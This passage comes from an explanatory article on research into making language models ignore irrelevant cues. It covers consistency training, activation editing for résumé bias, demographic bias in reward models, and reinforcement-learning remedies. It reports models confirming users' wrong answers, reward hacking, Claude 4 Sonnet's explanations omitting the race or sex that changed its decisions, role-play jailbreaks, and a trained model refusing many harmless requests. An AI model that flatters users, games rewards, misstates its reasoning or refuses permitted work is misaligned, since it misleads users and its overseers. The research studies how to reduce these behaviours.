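Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Before any training, they tested the idea on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by overwriting its activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49 to 86 percent. This is about the highest share possible, because the model was 61 percent accurate and, if its errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, it would pick the user's option 13 percent of the time even without the user's influence. Activation consistency training then trains the model to produce similar activations without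 overwriting. It penalises the squared distance between the wrapped-prompt and clean-prompt activations on the tokens that end both prompts.

The table shows how often three models avoided the user's wrong answer, and their accuracy without any cue on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Model | Measure | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Avoids the wrong answer | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
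| | MMLU | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Avoids the wrong answer | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| | MMLU | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoids the wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| | MMLU | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods helped the Gemma models much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already fairly resistant (and is now several generations old). Training on the model's own answers mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older GPT-3.5 instead, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4 percent.

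Consistency training trains a model to repeat its behaviour on clean prompts, whether or not that behaviour is right. If the model answers a clean prompt incorrectly, it learns to give the same wrong answer when the user disagrees. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they kept only prompts to which the model had responded safely.

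Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to misbehave in various ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In models that tended to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, training on activations raised the confirmation rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. Training on answers raised the rate by an average of 10.0 points, but the direction of the change varied too much between runs to rule out chance. The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 points respectively.

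Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic models followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacking took many forms. Across their methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions, so the danger may be smaller for ordinary chatbots.

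### Moving activations to a neutral point

A developer can also edit a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, turned to this method after finding that instructions were unreliable. They asked models to screen résumés and told them not to discriminate. With a short prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates were almost equal. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 points.

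The models' stated reasons did not show that race or sex had affected their decisions. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but it never mentioned either in its explanations.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks first ran each open model on the short scenarios behind DiscrimEval, the test with yes-or-no decisions. At every layer, they averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction u in the space of activations, and the midpoint between them gives a neutral value b along that direction. During screening, the program changes each activation v to

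v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose the white average lies at 3 along the direction and the Black average at 1, so the midpoint is 2. Activations at 2.7 and 1.2 both move to 2, and their components at right angles to the direction stay the same. The same adjustment is made for sex along a second direction.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. The method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models. They also covered only two races and two sexes.

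### Reward models that react to "I am a woman"

Reinforcement learning makes a chatbot more likely to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Those scores can come to depend on demographic statements, as well as on length and flattery.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained a reward model on answers to legal questions from Reddit, using votes to determine which answers people preferred. They then made two copies of individual answers, adding "I am a woman." to the start of one and "I am a man." to the start of the other. The reward model scored the copy with "I am a woman." higher about 90 percent of the time.

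As with ranked résumés, a tiny preference can decide such a comparison, so a second test is more informative. The reward model picked the better of two different answers 79 percent of the time. This rose to about 85 percent when the better answer came with "I am a woman." and the worse one with "I am a man." It fell to about 70 percent when the researchers swapped the statements. The statements could therefore outweigh a real difference in quality in a sizeable share of cases.

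The direction of the bias depended on the data. Reward models trained on Reddit data generally preferred "I am black." to "I am white.", while those trained on a set of machine-written answers from Anthropic tended to have the opposite preference. The underlying language models differed in their preferences before this training and resembled each other afterwards. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias came mostly from the preference data.

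To reduce this effect, they augmented the training data with three copies of every example, putting randomly chosen statements in front of the answers and keeping the original preference. With a Llama 2 reward model, this greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy. The reward model still preferred answers with no statement, which seems reasonable, since a statement such as "I am a man." adds nothing to most legal advice.

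### Why rewards within one prompt are not enough

Demir and colleagues, working at Meta, studied how such preferences pass from the reward model to the chatbot. They began with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts whose conversations did not refer to people. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the prompt pairs they had labelled invariant. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with four remedies, training each for 1,000 steps and testing on pairs left out of training.

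Before training the model, the researchers measured the bias of the reward model, an open one called Skywork, by scoring identical answers under both prompts of a pair. The same answer scored 0.24 points higher on average if the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a Black one, and also 0.24 points higher if it mentioned a man rather than a woman. The reward model also slightly favoured answers tailored to the group, scoring them higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for sex.

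The general preference for white and male prompts has no effect on training. The algorithm, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to a prompt, then standardises their rewards by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If every answer to a man's prompt gains 0.24 points, so does the average, and the gain cancels out.

The bonus for tailoring doesn't cancel. Suppose a man and a woman each ask about mortgages, and the model can either explain the options plainly or add remarks about women's finances. The rewards could be as follows:

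| Prompt | Plain answer | Answer with remarks | Standardised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a man | 6 | 4 | +1 and −1 |
| From a woman | 3 | 5 | −1 and +1 |

Training then pushes the model to give men the plain answer and women the remarks. The rewards for each prompt are sound on their own, but the calculation never compares the man's response with the woman's.

### Scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt

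The four remedies of Demir and colleagues all add such a comparison:

- Response matching penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" instead of "she".
- Reward symmetrization scores every answer under both prompts and uses the average. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 therefore beats one with two scores of 5, although its scores are far less equal.
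- Reward expectation matching penalises the difference between the average reward of the answers to one prompt and the average reward of the answers to the other.
- Transformed reward expectation matching scores both sets of answers under the woman's prompt and compares the averages, then does the same under the man's prompt.

A program swaps the demographic words in an answer before the answer is scored under the other prompt, so "The female patient" becomes "The male patient". The program follows fixed rules and doesn't change names or phrases such as "Black Friday".

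Suppose the average rewards for the mortgage answers are:

| Scored under | Answers to the woman | Answers to the man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's prompt | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The man's prompt | 5.5 | 7 | 1.5 |

Plain reward expectation matching compares the two averages under their own prompts, 6 and 7. It therefore treats the woman's answers as worse and rewards whatever raises their score, which may be more remarks about women. But rewards under different prompts have no common scale, because reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding two points to the score of every answer to the man would not change how well the reward model fits its training data.

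Transformed matching compares numbers only within a row, where any such constant cancels. Write x for the woman's prompt and y for an answer to it, x′ and y′ for the man's, r for the reward, τ for the word swap and E for the average. The penalty is

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

In the example it equals ½ × 1² + ½ × 1.5², or 1.625.

The algorithm needs a reward for each answer, so Demir and colleagues turn this penalty into a correction. For example, an answer to the woman might score 2 points above the other answers to her when paired with her prompt, but 1 point below them when paired with the man's. With a weight of 0.1, the correction is 0.1 × (−1 × 2 + 1.5 × (−1)), or −0.35, which the algorithm adds to the standardised reward. This makes an answer less likely if it scores well only when the user is a woman.

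A model can earn the same average reward for men and women and still give them different answers. If it advised men to invest and women to save, and the reward model scored both kinds of advice equally, the penalty would be zero.

### What reinforcement learning did to the model

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but less invariant. The resulting model had the largest gap on DiscrimEval and the lowest accuracy on benchmark questions that call for treating groups equally. Three language models also scored free-text answers on whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would be the same for another group, and whether the answer avoided uninvited remarks about the group. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered all four scores.

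For example, in one pair of prompts, users asked how to help a white grandmother or a Black grandmother find a Medicare plan. After ordinary training, the model gave normal advice about the white grandmother but said the Black grandmother needed "culturally competent, patient-centered support", and the pair scored 47 out of 100. After transformed matching, the model gave normal advice about both, and the pair scored 95.

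All the remedies slowed the growth of the gaps without preventing it. Even with reward expectation matching, the final gap on DiscrimEval was far larger than that of the model before reinforcement learning. Reverting to that earlier model is not much of a solution, because it was not very helpful. Transformed matching scored highest on free text, and most of its remaining failures were unnecessary remarks or disclaimers.

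Response matching did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse in free text. When a user asked about the role of a male change-management executive, the model described a manager of strategy and risk. For a female executive, it added a section on being a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". The pair scored only 27 out of 100, even though the two next-token distributions were very similar on average. A small difference at each token gives a long answer many chances to diverge, while a yes-or-no answer has only one. If each token had a 1 percent chance of starting a phrase that the other prompt would not have produced, a 300-token answer would contain at least one such phrase 95 percent of the time.

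Some multiple-choice tests did not detect the problem. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers, the model looked less biased after ordinary reinforcement learning, even though its free-text answers had become worse on every criterion.

Reward symmetrization reduced stereotypes but failed in another way, because it let the model add whole paragraphs about the user's group. In one pair, the model gave a man who asked about fixed and variable mortgage rates a neutral comparison, but told a woman who asked the same question that "women often prefer fixed-rate mortgages". Demir and colleagues suspect that such remarks score well under both prompts, in which case averaging the two scores wouldn't discourage the model from making them.

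Each judge of the free-text answers saw only one answer at a time and had to imagine how it would have differed for another group. The judge could therefore miss small but systematic differences, as could OpenAI's judge of ChatGPT's answers. The experiments also used only one small model and one reward model, so how fast larger chatbots lose invariance in training remains unknown.

### Accuracy lost and transfer to new attributes

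The methods differ more in how far their effects generalize beyond the training pairs than in their downsides. The studies used different models and tests, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| Method | Effect on ordinary performance | Effect beyond the training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing | None visible in how well the classifier ranked comments by toxicity | Small reduction for new identity words |
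| Consistency training on answers | MMLU accuracy changed by −1.2 to +1.8 points | Worked on new subjects and some new kinds of jailbreak |
| Activation editing | MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points | Worked for colleges that hint at race |
| Augmenting a reward model's data | Little change in accuracy | Partial reduction for a different attribute |
| Transformed matching | About the same reward as ordinary training | Tested only on race and sex |

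Activation editing has the most convincing evidence of transfer. Karvonen and Marks computed the edit's directions from short scenarios and then tested the edit on real résumés. Some of these mentioned an alumni group but had no name, so a list of names would not have covered them. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this preference, although a college can also indicate prestige or region.

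To test whether invariance transfers between attributes, Kumar and colleagues trained a reward model with statements about race and tested it with statements about sex, and vice versa. The test statements affected the model's accuracy less than they did without augmentation, but more than when training and testing used the same attribute. A bank that trains its model to ignore first names on job applications should therefore test separately whether the model ignores, for instance, membership in a women's sports club.

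### Training away differences that should remain

A model that learns to ignore an attribute may also ignore it where it matters. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the pairing penalty only to non-toxic comments, where a swap rarely changes the right answer. This restriction had little effect. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 24.1 to 2.9 points, although some of those gaps were justified. The network had learned nearly identical internal representations for the identity words, so it could hardly distinguish them in any comment.

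Consistency training can overshoot in a similar way. Irpan and colleagues also used it against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in a story or a role-play so that the model complies. On one test, training on answers cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests from a set designed to resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.1 to 73.1 percent. It had refused every clean prompt in the training data, so it may have learned to refuse anything that looked similar. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would help. After training on activations instead, attacks still succeeded 52.2 percent of the time, but the model answered 95.2 percent of the harmless requests.

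The sycophancy data have a similar gap. The user's opinion was wrong in every wrapped prompt, so training never penalized a model for ignoring it. In ordinary use, a user who disagrees may have a good reason, and a model should take that into account.

Activation editing is the least selective of these methods because it applies to every token at every layer. That may suit a program that only screens résumés. In a medical chatbot, the same edit could make the model worse at distinguishing between men's and women's kidney function. Karvonen and Marks didn't test questions about such differences separately.

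Demir and colleagues tested selective training by mixing invariant pairs with pairs labelled dependent, where a good answer uses the information about race or sex, and applying the remedies only to the invariant pairs. Answer quality on the dependent pairs stayed close to its starting level, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it. But the model trained with transformed matching answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer was to treat groups differently. Transformed matching also no longer helped on DiscrimEval, where the model's gap grew as large as under ordinary training.
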